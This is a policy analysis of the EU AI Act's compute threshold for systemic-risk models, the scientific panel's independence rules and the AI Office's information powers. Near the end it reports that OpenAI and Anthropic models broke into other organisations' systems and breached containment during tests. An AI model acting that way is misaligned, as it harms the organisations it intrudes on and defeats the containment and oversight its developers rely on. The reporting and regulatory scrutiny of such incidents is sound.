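All four figures are above the recommended 10^26. A threshold indexed from December 2023 would have passed 10^26 between about May and August 2025, so Erben and colleagues' number was close to what indexing alone would have given when they finished their work. But the result depends heavily on the base date. Indexing from August 2025, when providers' duties first applied, would put today's threshold at only 6 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25. The four- to fivefold growth rate also comes from data for 2018 to 2024, and growth may have slowed since then.

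Indexing is appropriate if the goal is to follow the most advanced models. Holding the level of capability constant would have required lowering the threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model would now need only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to match one trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. The two goals lead to thresholds more than a thousandfold apart, and better measurement cannot settle which goal is right. The Act's definition favours following the most advanced models, but its focus on systemic risk gives some support to holding capability constant.

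### How many models each threshold would cover

Erben and colleagues forecast the number of models above 10^25 FLOP for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their uncertainty ranges run from 25 to 2,007 models. Part of that spread reflects growth between the dates, but the forecast is still too wide for planning, because a small team could examine 25 models closely but no regulator could do that for 2,000.

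Other forecasts are narrower. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the world's total AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Their central estimate for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). They assume that total compute grows about 4.1 times a year. To get that figure, they averaged a detailed forecast of 3.4 with a historical rate of 6.3, giving the forecast three times the weight, which they describe as a subjective choice.

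They also forecast how many new models each year would use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The central estimate stays at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want to cover, so a dynamic threshold at a tenth of the largest run might cover about the right number without repeated changes to the law. The forecast also gives a rough idea of how over-inclusive a fixed threshold would become. If about 15 models are near the frontier at the end of 2028, then around nine in ten of the 165 models above 10^25 would be well behind it, as would about four in five of those above 10^26.

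Epoch AI's central projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, which suggests that the recommended threshold may already be too low for its purpose. Its projection for the start of 2026 was 10 models, which was within the target. Its estimates for 2030 range from 61 models in a conservative scenario to 528 in an aggressive one. All three forecasts draw on Epoch AI's data, and its database of notable models leaves out many smaller ones. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, of which only 156 met its test of notability.

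None of these figures forecasts how many models the AI Office will supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will never be on sale in the EU, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose models. However, companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 provides a check on the recommended threshold of 10^26 at about the time Erben and colleagues were finishing their study. Of the 25 models with compute estimates, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. The other eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. The recommended threshold would therefore have covered between two and ten of the listed models, which is at or below the bottom of the target range. It would probably have missed GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were both released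 earlier that year and were near the frontier. The existing threshold still covered Inflection-2, a 2023 model that the leading models had long since overtaken.

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Even a list containing only names would let outsiders check the forecasts, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published one yet.

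### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest known example of a model that the EU threshold misses. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and reported that it matched OpenAI's o1, then among the most advanced models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. R1 therefore arguably had high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek built it by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and Erben and colleagues estimate that this later stage used about 20% of R1's total compute. That implies a total of around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

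Small amounts of extra training can also make a large difference. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Small models still seem to lack the flexibility of large ones across different subjects, so a gain on one test doesn't give a model high-impact capabilities. But it does show why, as Erben and colleagues write, compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but not performance on an individual task. Systemic risk may well come from a model's skill at an individual task, such as finding security flaws in software.

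Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. She also objected that the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds have no clear scientific basis and that the laws don't explain how to measure compute in newer kinds of model.

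Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They answer the objection about measurement with their proposed counting rules, and the objection about arbitrary numbers with their target of 10 to 20 models. For small models that outperform large ones, they again rely on individual designation. Their answer about data quality is less convincing. They write that the threshold should be adjusted when better data lets developers get more capability from less compute. That would normally mean lowering it, but elsewhere they treat lowering it as a last resort.

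Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time to answer each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below the threshold as powerful as one above it. The extra time eventually stops helping unless researchers find better ways to use it. Counting this compute toward the threshold would be awkward, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. Erben and colleagues leave it out because the companies using a model usually decide how much computing time to give it.

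Industry has an interest in this debate too. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) asked the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds, arguing that cheaper training methods and specialised small models make them a poor measure of risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, although the authors say the views are their own. The paper's argument is close to Hooker's and has to be judged on the same evidence. But evidence that compute is a flawed measure doesn't show whether the EU should impose fewer duties or just find a better way of deciding who has them.

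### Measuring capability directly

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a report from the pool, could supply much of the missing evidence. It proposes that the regulator collect models' scores on a varied set of existing benchmarks. Its main tool, according to the abstract in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, is principal components analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related measurements to a few. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single combined score can capture much of the difference between them. The regulator could then compare each model's score with those of the most advanced models.

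The Commission could use such scores, together with compute figures, to fill in the error table with real models. Someone would still have to decide how close to the top a model must be to "match" the most advanced ones, and moving that cut-off would change the number of errors at every compute threshold.

Erben and colleagues note that benchmark scores can change with the wording of a question and that most benchmarks test narrow skills. Even without deliberate cheating, a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. Since nobody can run a benchmark before the model exists, benchmarks are better suited to checking a compute threshold than to replacing it.

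### Findings that would justify a change

The Commission would have good grounds for raising the threshold to 10^26 if tests of a representative group of models between 10^25 and 10^26 found few with high-impact capabilities, and if the AI Office could designate the exceptions quickly. A long list of covered models is weaker evidence, because a heavy workload for the office doesn't mean the models are harmless. Under the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, the evidence already leans towards a higher threshold, since many models above 10^25 date from 2023 and 2024 and no longer match the most advanced models.

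Lowering the threshold would require evidence that models below 10^25 FLOP repeatedly match the most advanced ones and that the AI Office keeps finding them too late. DeepSeek-R1 alone is not enough, because the Commission can designate a single model. A threshold low enough to include it, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would also cover many weaker models from earlier years. Erben and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might need an added condition, such as a development date, to exclude those older models.

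If compute stopped separating stronger models from weaker ones, moving the threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other, and the Commission should replace it. Comparing models released at about the same time, so that improvements in algorithms don't distort the result, would show whether those trained with more compute still get higher capability scores. Heim and Koessler think "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms, is a promising alternative. Erben and colleagues say compute thresholds would fail completely if companies stopped training larger models and made most of their progress through additional training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in their data, but those data end in 2024. Repeating the check on models from 2025 and 2026 would require compute figures that most leading companies have not published.

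## The AI Act's scientific panel and its conflict-of-interest rules

The AI Act gives the Commission a standing group of 60 outside experts, called the scientific panel. The panel could advise the Commission on the 10^25 FLOP threshold and ask it to obtain figures that companies have not published. It can start work on an opinion about the threshold without a request, but it cannot make the Commission change the number. Members may not work for AI providers while they serve. For most other ties to industry, such as shares, company-funded research or a recent job at an AI company, the rules require disclosure, and the Commission decides case by case whether to exclude the person.

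### Who sits on the panel

The Commission must choose experts who have up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge and are independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants and the panel still covers the necessary fields.

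The Commission filled all 60 places. Its list of members includes 49 nationals of those countries, one more than the minimum, and at least one national of every EU member state. The quotas are based on nationality rather than place of work, and two of the three Italians work at Oxford and Cambridge, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*. Most members are academics, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society.

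Some panel members have already taken part in the debate over the threshold. Yoshua Bengio supported a revision in 2025, and Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi wrote reports for the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts. If the panel endorsed those reports, its endorsement would be less independent than it might appear.

The Commission pays members only when it appoints them as rapporteur, who leads the work, or as contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. All members can claim travel expenses. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the panel's secretariat, which identifies and manages members' conflicts of interest. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure, and the Commission decides whether to renew each member's term. These arrangements leave the panel less independent of the regulator than of the companies.

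### Advice, alerts and requests for information

The panel's main job is to advise the AI Office. Its tasks under Article 68 include advising on which models pose systemic risk and helping to develop benchmarks and other ways to test capabilities. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions without undue delay, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague enough that the Commission could use it to withhold an opinion it found awkward, although it would have to defend doing so.

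The panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert about a particular model if a majority of its members vote to do so, which takes at least 31 votes if all 60 places are filled. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, an alert must concern either a concrete risk at EU level or a model that appears to meet the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model or designate it as a systemic risk.

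Alerts matter most for models below the compute threshold. If another model like DeepSeek-R1 matched the leading models with less than 10^25 FLOP, the panel could ask the Commission to look at it without any change in the law. Repeated alerts of this kind would also be evidence for lowering the threshold. But the regulation does not require anyone to publish alerts or the AI Office's response to them, so outsiders might never see that evidence.

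Requests for information have a lower voting requirement but more conditions. A rapporteur can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a provider if at least a third of the members agree (20 on a full panel). The rapporteur must show that the work would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office again has two weeks to accept or refuse. If it accepts, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see the documents, and only for a limited time, so the other 57 members would have to rely on their account of the data.

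A request for test results would be easier to justify for an opinion on the threshold than a request for compute figures, because outsiders know much less about what models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP can do than about how much compute was used to train them.

### Whether the panel can start a revision

Only the Commission can adopt a delegated act to change the threshold. Neither Article 68 nor the regulation mentions a role for the panel in revising it, but advice on classifying models would naturally include advice on the threshold used to classify them. Under Article 7 of the regulation, members may also begin any of the panel's tasks on their own initiative. They could therefore draft an opinion on whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold, and if the panel adopted it, the secretariat would normally have to publish it.

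Such an opinion might carry legal weight because, under *Pfizer*, an institution must justify departing from expert advice. The Commission had requested the opinion in that case, and a court might treat an unrequested one differently. Even so, the Commission would find it hard to justify a new threshold while ignoring a published opinion from its own panel. It cannot stop panel members from raising the subject, even if it never asks them about the threshold.

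The Commission would not have to pay members who did so, because it pays only for work that the AI Office requests. They might also lack data, since only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can request company documents. Without the Commission's cooperation, they would have to rely on public information or hold a hearing. Any three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with companies, researchers and campaigners. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, so a hearing would also show which companies had tried to influence the opinion.

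### How the independence rule became narrower

The Commission's draft of October 2024 had a broad conflict-of-interest rule that barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider. It also listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, quoted both provisions in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) and wanted the draft to go further by stating that anyone who declared a conflict was ineligible.

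The final text loosened the conflict-of-interest rules instead. Article 10 still requires experts to be independent of any provider, but it defines this as being neither an employee of a provider nor in a contractual relationship with one during the term, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The general ban on financial interests and the criterion about absence of conflict were dropped. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) described the change as a narrowing and noted that the new text does not expressly treat work for think tanks or copyright holders as a problem. The regulatory reporter Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, also listed conflicts of interest among the significant changes. The Commission did accept another ICCL suggestion, a deadline for the AI Office to answer the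 panel's requests.

The closing words of Article 10 are ambiguous. On a strict reading, the rule bars every job or contract with a provider, and the words "which could affect" give the reason for the ban. On a looser reading, it bars only those that could affect a member's independence, and the Commission decides which ones could.

The strict reading has odd results. Anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider. The Act's definition of a provider also includes any body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A university that built a chatbot for its students could therefore count as a provider, and the rule would then exclude its entire staff. The looser reading avoids these results, but it would let the Commission approve a paid consultancy that it considered harmless.

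The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) states the rule more strictly. It leaves out the words "which could affect" and applies the ban from the date of application. But a call for applicants cannot amend a regulation, so a member accused of breaking the rule could still rely on the regulation's looser wording.

Article 68 of the Act could support a broader rule than either reading of Article 10, because it requires independence from any provider and does not limit this to jobs and contracts. An implementing regulation cannot override the Act it implements, so a critic could argue that someone with a large shareholding in an AI company fails the Act's test, even though Article 10 does not mention shares.

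### What members must declare

Every applicant had to complete a declaration of interests, and the Commission must publish the declarations of those it appoints. Applicants had to declare any jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, legal representation and membership of decision-making or scientific advisory bodies from the past five years. They also had to state whether they or their research institution had received grants, fellowships or other support from an organisation with an interest in the panel's field, including non-profits.

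Applicants must declare current investments worth more than €10,000 in any one company, or that give them at least 5% of its voting rights. They must also declare relevant patents and copyrights, positions they have publicly defended on behalf of an interest, and any interests of their spouse, children or parents that could seem to undermine their independence. A final question covers anything else that might raise doubts. Members must update the form when their circumstances change and include upcoming activities, such as a job they have agreed to take at an AI company.

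The form has no column for amounts, so a reader cannot tell a €5,000 grant from a €5 million one unless the applicant volunteers the figure. The Commission also takes technical steps to keep the declarations out of search engine results, which protects family members' privacy but makes the information harder to find.

Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. A conflict is an interest that may compromise the person's independence, or that others may reasonably think compromises it. If staff find one, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, from drafting an opinion or from a vote.

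### Four invented experts

A professor whose laboratory is funded by a grant from an AI company is probably not barred by Article 10 if the company signed the grant agreement with her university, because she has no contract with a provider herself. If she signed it personally, her eligibility depends on whether the contract could affect her independence. She must declare the grant either way. Critics could have argued that the grant was one of the "other interests" prohibited by the 2024 draft.

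The second expert owns €50,000 of shares in a company that develops frontier models. The draft would have excluded him, but the final text does not, because owning shares is neither employment nor, in the ordinary sense, a contract with the company. He must declare the investment, and the Commission can restrict his role. If he held €9,000 of shares in each of five AI companies, the question about investments would not cover any of them, though the final question about other interests might.

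The third expert is an evaluator at a non-profit institute that tests models for dangerous capabilities. AI companies pay for half of the institute's work. Their contracts are with the institute, so Article 10, read literally, does not bar her. But her salary depends on those companies continuing to hire the institute, which may be a stronger tie than a small personal contract. Her work also gives her the kind of knowledge the panel most needs.

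The fourth expert left his research job at an AI company last month. That job doesn't prevent him from applying now, because the ban covers only current employment and contracts. He must declare it, since it falls within the past five years, and he must also declare any shares he still holds in the company above the limit. He has probably signed a confidentiality agreement that is still in force. Because that is a contract with a provider, the wording of the call would exclude him, though the looser reading of Article 10 might not. The agreement could also prevent him from telling the panel some of what he knows.

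Restrictions would work reasonably well for all four if the panel were advising on one company's model. The shareholder could leave the room while his colleagues discussed the company he had invested in. Restrictions work badly for advice on the threshold, which affects every provider. It is also hard to tell how an interest would bias someone's advice. Shareholders in a leading company might prefer the current threshold because it also burdens smaller competitors.

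### Waiting periods at two other EU agencies

Two older EU agencies that rely on outside scientists make people who leave industry wait before they can serve as experts. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the safety of products such as pesticides and food additives. Its 2017 independence policy set a two-year cooling-off period for experts who had worked for or advised companies in the field they would assess. The policy also excluded people with financial investments in those companies and limited private funding to 25% of the research budget an expert manages.

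The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs, has generally taken past interests into account for three years after they end. People who currently work for a drug company or own shares in one cannot sit on the EMA's scientific committees.

Under either agency's approach, the researcher who left last month would have to wait and the shareholder would have to sell. Under EFSA's limit on research funding, the professor could serve only if the company provided at most a quarter of her budget. The AI panel has no limit on research funding and no waiting period before or after a term, so a member could start a job at an AI company the day after leaving.

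A waiting period is a bigger drawback in AI than in food safety because knowledge goes out of date so quickly. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, they will be 16 to 25 times larger by the time an expert has been away from a frontier developer for two years. A two-year rule would also have applied to Miles Brundage, an American member of the present panel, who left OpenAI in October 2024, about 19 months before the Commission appointed him.

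### The panel's first six months

The European Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Safety incidents soon took up much of the panel's time. At a special meeting on 9 October, it discussed cases in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models do, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

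The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members discussed the scope of their first work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The compute threshold was not on the list, although the Commission had named "compute measurements and thresholds" as an area of expertise when it recruited the panel.

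The panel could still give an opinion on the threshold. The AI Office invited members to propose topics for future work, so any of them could have suggested it. The work on evaluations could also help indirectly, by showing which models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP match the most advanced ones. But as of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any request for the panel's advice on changing the threshold.

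### Strict rules and a small pool of experts

In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission, ICCL argues for strict rules. It argues that AI companies have spent years funding universities and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly, so officials cannot manage conflicts and must eliminate them. ICCL expects this to be feasible because the Commission and the member states already fund leading academics. If there were too few experts without conflicts, ICCL suggests, those with conflicts could join the advisory forum, a separate body that includes industry.

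The letter also points out a legal risk. In *D&A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (C-291/22 P), decided in March 2024, a drug company successfully challenged an EU decision in a dispute over experts' impartiality. Loose rules for the panel can likewise help an AI company overturn a decision, as well as influence one. For example, if a decision relied on the panel's advice, the company could claim that a member had an interest in a competitor.

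Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, takes the opposite view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). He writes that the best AI experts often have some connection to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He considers this acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. He is more worried that the national quotas could fill seats with generalists who know little about advanced models. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had similarly warned in its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) that scarce expertise may exist only in certain regions and that a limit of three experts per country could exclude some of it.

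Zenner's test is sensible, but the Commission would have to show that the panel passes it. Outsiders can count how many members have industry ties from the published declarations. They can learn much less from them about how strong those ties are or what restrictions the Commission has imposed, since the regulation does not require it to publish the restrictions.

Recent disputes over other advisers show how quickly such questions can damage trust. In June 2026 the Commission's choice of the chair of Siemens as an adviser on industrial AI drew criticism over conflicts of interest (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*). In July, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised a separate United Nations panel for publishing no declarations of its members' interests,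 but stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts.

The EU panel's membership does not appear to have caused a similarly prominent dispute, and the panel's published declarations already meet one of the demands made of the UN. Ties to donors could still cause problems, because a member whose research depends on a foundation that invests in AI companies would have to declare the funding, but Article 10 would not bar them.

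When the Commission seeks advice on the threshold, it could avoid much of the trade-off between expertise and independence by applying stricter conflict-of-interest standards to the experts who draft the advice than to those who supply evidence. Estimating compute and counting the models above a given threshold requires little inside knowledge of AI companies. Judging what those models can do requires more, but the panel could get that evidence from members with industry ties, or through a hearing, without letting the people who supply it write the conclusions. A rapporteur and two contributors would do most of the drafting, and Article 7 already requires the Commission to consider possible conflicts when it appoints them. The Commission should be able to find three people among 60 experts who have no recent income from AI companies and no shares in them.

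## What the AI Office can find out from companies

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand much of the evidence about AI models that outsiders cannot get. It sent its first formal questions that month, reportedly to more than 30 companies, and later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which they had lost control of their models. Published accounts of these questions do not mention training compute. The AI Office's compute figures probably come mainly from the notifications that providers have had to send since August 2025, which cover only models above the current threshold.

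### What only the companies know

Training compute is easier to estimate from outside than the other facts that companies keep to themselves. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are usually good enough to tell a model trained with 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 10^26. The method works less well for the newest closed models, because developers now spend an undisclosed share of their compute on further training after a model has learned from text. Outsiders also can't assume that a newer and better model took more compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded from indirect evidence that GPT-5 had probably taken less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Companies know their own figures much more precisely, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines state that it expects a provider's estimate to be accurate to within 30%.

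Outsiders cannot test unreleased models. They can only extrapolate from released ones and read what developers choose to announce. This lack of information is a serious problem for anyone revising a threshold, because a new threshold normally takes at least three months to come into force and would first apply to models that developers are testing now.

Outsiders can only partly measure what a model can do without safeguards. A released model usually refuses dangerous requests, and separate filters may block others, so an outside test measures the model and its safeguards together. Testers who get around the safeguards establish only a minimum for what the model can do. If a developer has published the model's parameters, anyone can retrain it to stop refusing and then test it properly. Outsiders therefore know more about open models than about closed ones trained with the same compute.

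Outsiders know least about how companies use their own models internally. A developer may rely on its newest model for programming and research months before customers can use it, and nobody outside the company can measure this. The AI Act does little to fill the gap. Under Recital 97, the Act's duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

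Voluntary disclosure has not improved matters. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. The 2025 index found companies most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

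The AI Office could still collect much of the evidence it needs to choose between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 without using its powers. Many models in that range are already on sale, so its staff could run benchmarks on them as ordinary customers. But they would need the companies to confirm which models are in the range and to provide versions without safeguards. They would also need access to the most advanced models, including those not on general sale, for comparison.

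### Notifications, requests and evaluations

Providers must send the Commission some evidence without being asked. A notification under Article 52 must include the information showing that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, normally its training compute. Providers must also report models they know will cross the threshold, so the Commission should learn of some models before their training ends.

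However, notifications can show that the threshold covers too many models but not that it misses any, because models below 10^25 FLOP don't generate notifications. The arguments that providers submit when they contest the presumption are biased in the same direction, because a company has reason to submit its test results only if its model is weak.

The Commission has to ask providers for information about models below the threshold. Under Article 91, it can request the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, which includes training compute and training time. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to keep this documentation, though some publish the details anyway, as DeepSeek did. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose,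 specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines.

Article 92 also lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting the AI Board. The Office can do this when a provider's answers to a request are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or to investigate systemic risks from a model already classed as posing them. The Act mentions access through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model) and access to source code. The law firm CMS reports that the Commission's draft of the detailed rules added the model's weights (its parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The final rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

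The AI Office can evaluate an undesignated model below the threshold only on the first of these grounds. Its evaluation power is therefore weaker for finding models the Act misses than for examining those it already covers.

Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or for refusing access to a model. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which would be hard if the provider had understated its compute by a third, because outside estimates can be off by much more than that. It would be easier if the Commission had also asked for the number of chips, the training time and the size of the data, because a provider that falsified the total would have to falsify all of these consistently.

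Employees could also expose a false answer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and others who work with AI providers. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints too, although they rarely know how that model was trained.

Developers that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI have also promised to send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each model with systemic risk by the time they put it on the market. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). These reports are probably the AI Office's best regular source on capabilities. But the companies choose and run most of the tests,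 so the results may be hard to compare across developers.

### Using enforcement data to revise the threshold

The AI Act does not say whether the Commission may use information collected for enforcement to revise the threshold. By contrast, the main EU regulation on enforcing competition law allows the Commission to use what it collects "only for the purpose for which it was acquired", while the Digital Markets Act allows use for any of that act's purposes.

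The Commission has a good argument for reusing data it already holds. Article 78, on confidentiality, limits authorities to requesting data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers under the Act, and amending the threshold is one of the Commission's powers. It would have a weaker case for requesting data solely to revise the threshold. Article 91(1) covers information needed to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, and a company could object that its compliance does not depend on what the threshold should be.

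A request from the scientific panel could avoid this objection. Article 91(3) allows the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its tasks, which include advising on which models pose systemic risk. If the panel started an opinion on the threshold, it could ask the Commission to collect compute figures and test results for that stated purpose. The panel would have to meet the conditions for such requests, but the legal basis would be much clearer.

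The AI Office may not be able to publish the data it collects. Article 78 protects trade secrets and confidential business information, and most companies would probably claim that the compute used for a particular model is both. EU courts generally presume that business information is no longer confidential after five years, but by then a model's compute figure would be of little use for setting a threshold.

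The Commission could publish totals instead. Suppose providers had notified 60 models, of which 35 used between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 used between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, and 10 used more. A table of these totals would show how many models each threshold would cover without naming any of them. These numbers are invented, and the Commission does not appear to have published even the total number of notifications. If a range contained only one or two models, competitors could guess whose they were, so the ranges would have to be wide. Outsiders would still have to trust the underlying figures unless someone independent checked them. Members of the scientific panel could check them when preparing an opinion and then publish their conclusion without the data.

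### The requests of August to November 2026

The AI Office first requested information under Article 91 in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), written by a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August, so 24 August is more likely to be right.

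The figure of more than 30 companies refers to those asked about copyright, according to a Euractiv report based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. These developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety. Virkkunen did not say how many, and explained that the Commission had already been in close contact with others.

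The safety questions covered protecting models from theft, giving external evaluators access, responding to their recommendations and monitoring how people use released models. The answers about external evaluators could indirectly help with the threshold by showing which companies let outsiders test model versions without safeguards. Some questions may also have concerned classification, since Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

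It is less clear what happens to a company that does not reply. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company for a refusal alone. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first send a second request and could fine the company if that also went unanswered. Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which fits a cautious first step.

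On 9 October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). In July, both American companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. They had told the Commission before the public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

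According to the European Commission, the AI Office asked the two companies about every instance in which their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. Asking about every instance makes selective disclosure riskier, because leaving one out could count as an incomplete answer. The replies could also reveal what unreleased models can do, since a model that escapes a test environment has shown a capability that its developer might not have published.

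The companies may dispute how far these duties extend. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office can ask about a model that has escaped testing in this way, but would have more trouble demanding the routine test results it needs to revise the threshold when a model has stayed inside the company.

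As of early December 2026, the Commission had not published the answers, and it does not appear to have announced any findings, fines or Article 92 evaluations as a result. It may want to avoid a confrontation. Soares reports that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and that President Trump had threatened the EU with serious consequences after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

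### Which governments could test Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, the British government's AI Security Institute had evaluated the model before that release, and Anthropic had also been working with the American government on testing it. There is no public sign that the AI Office ever received the preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that journalists asked in April whether the Office had access and got no answer.

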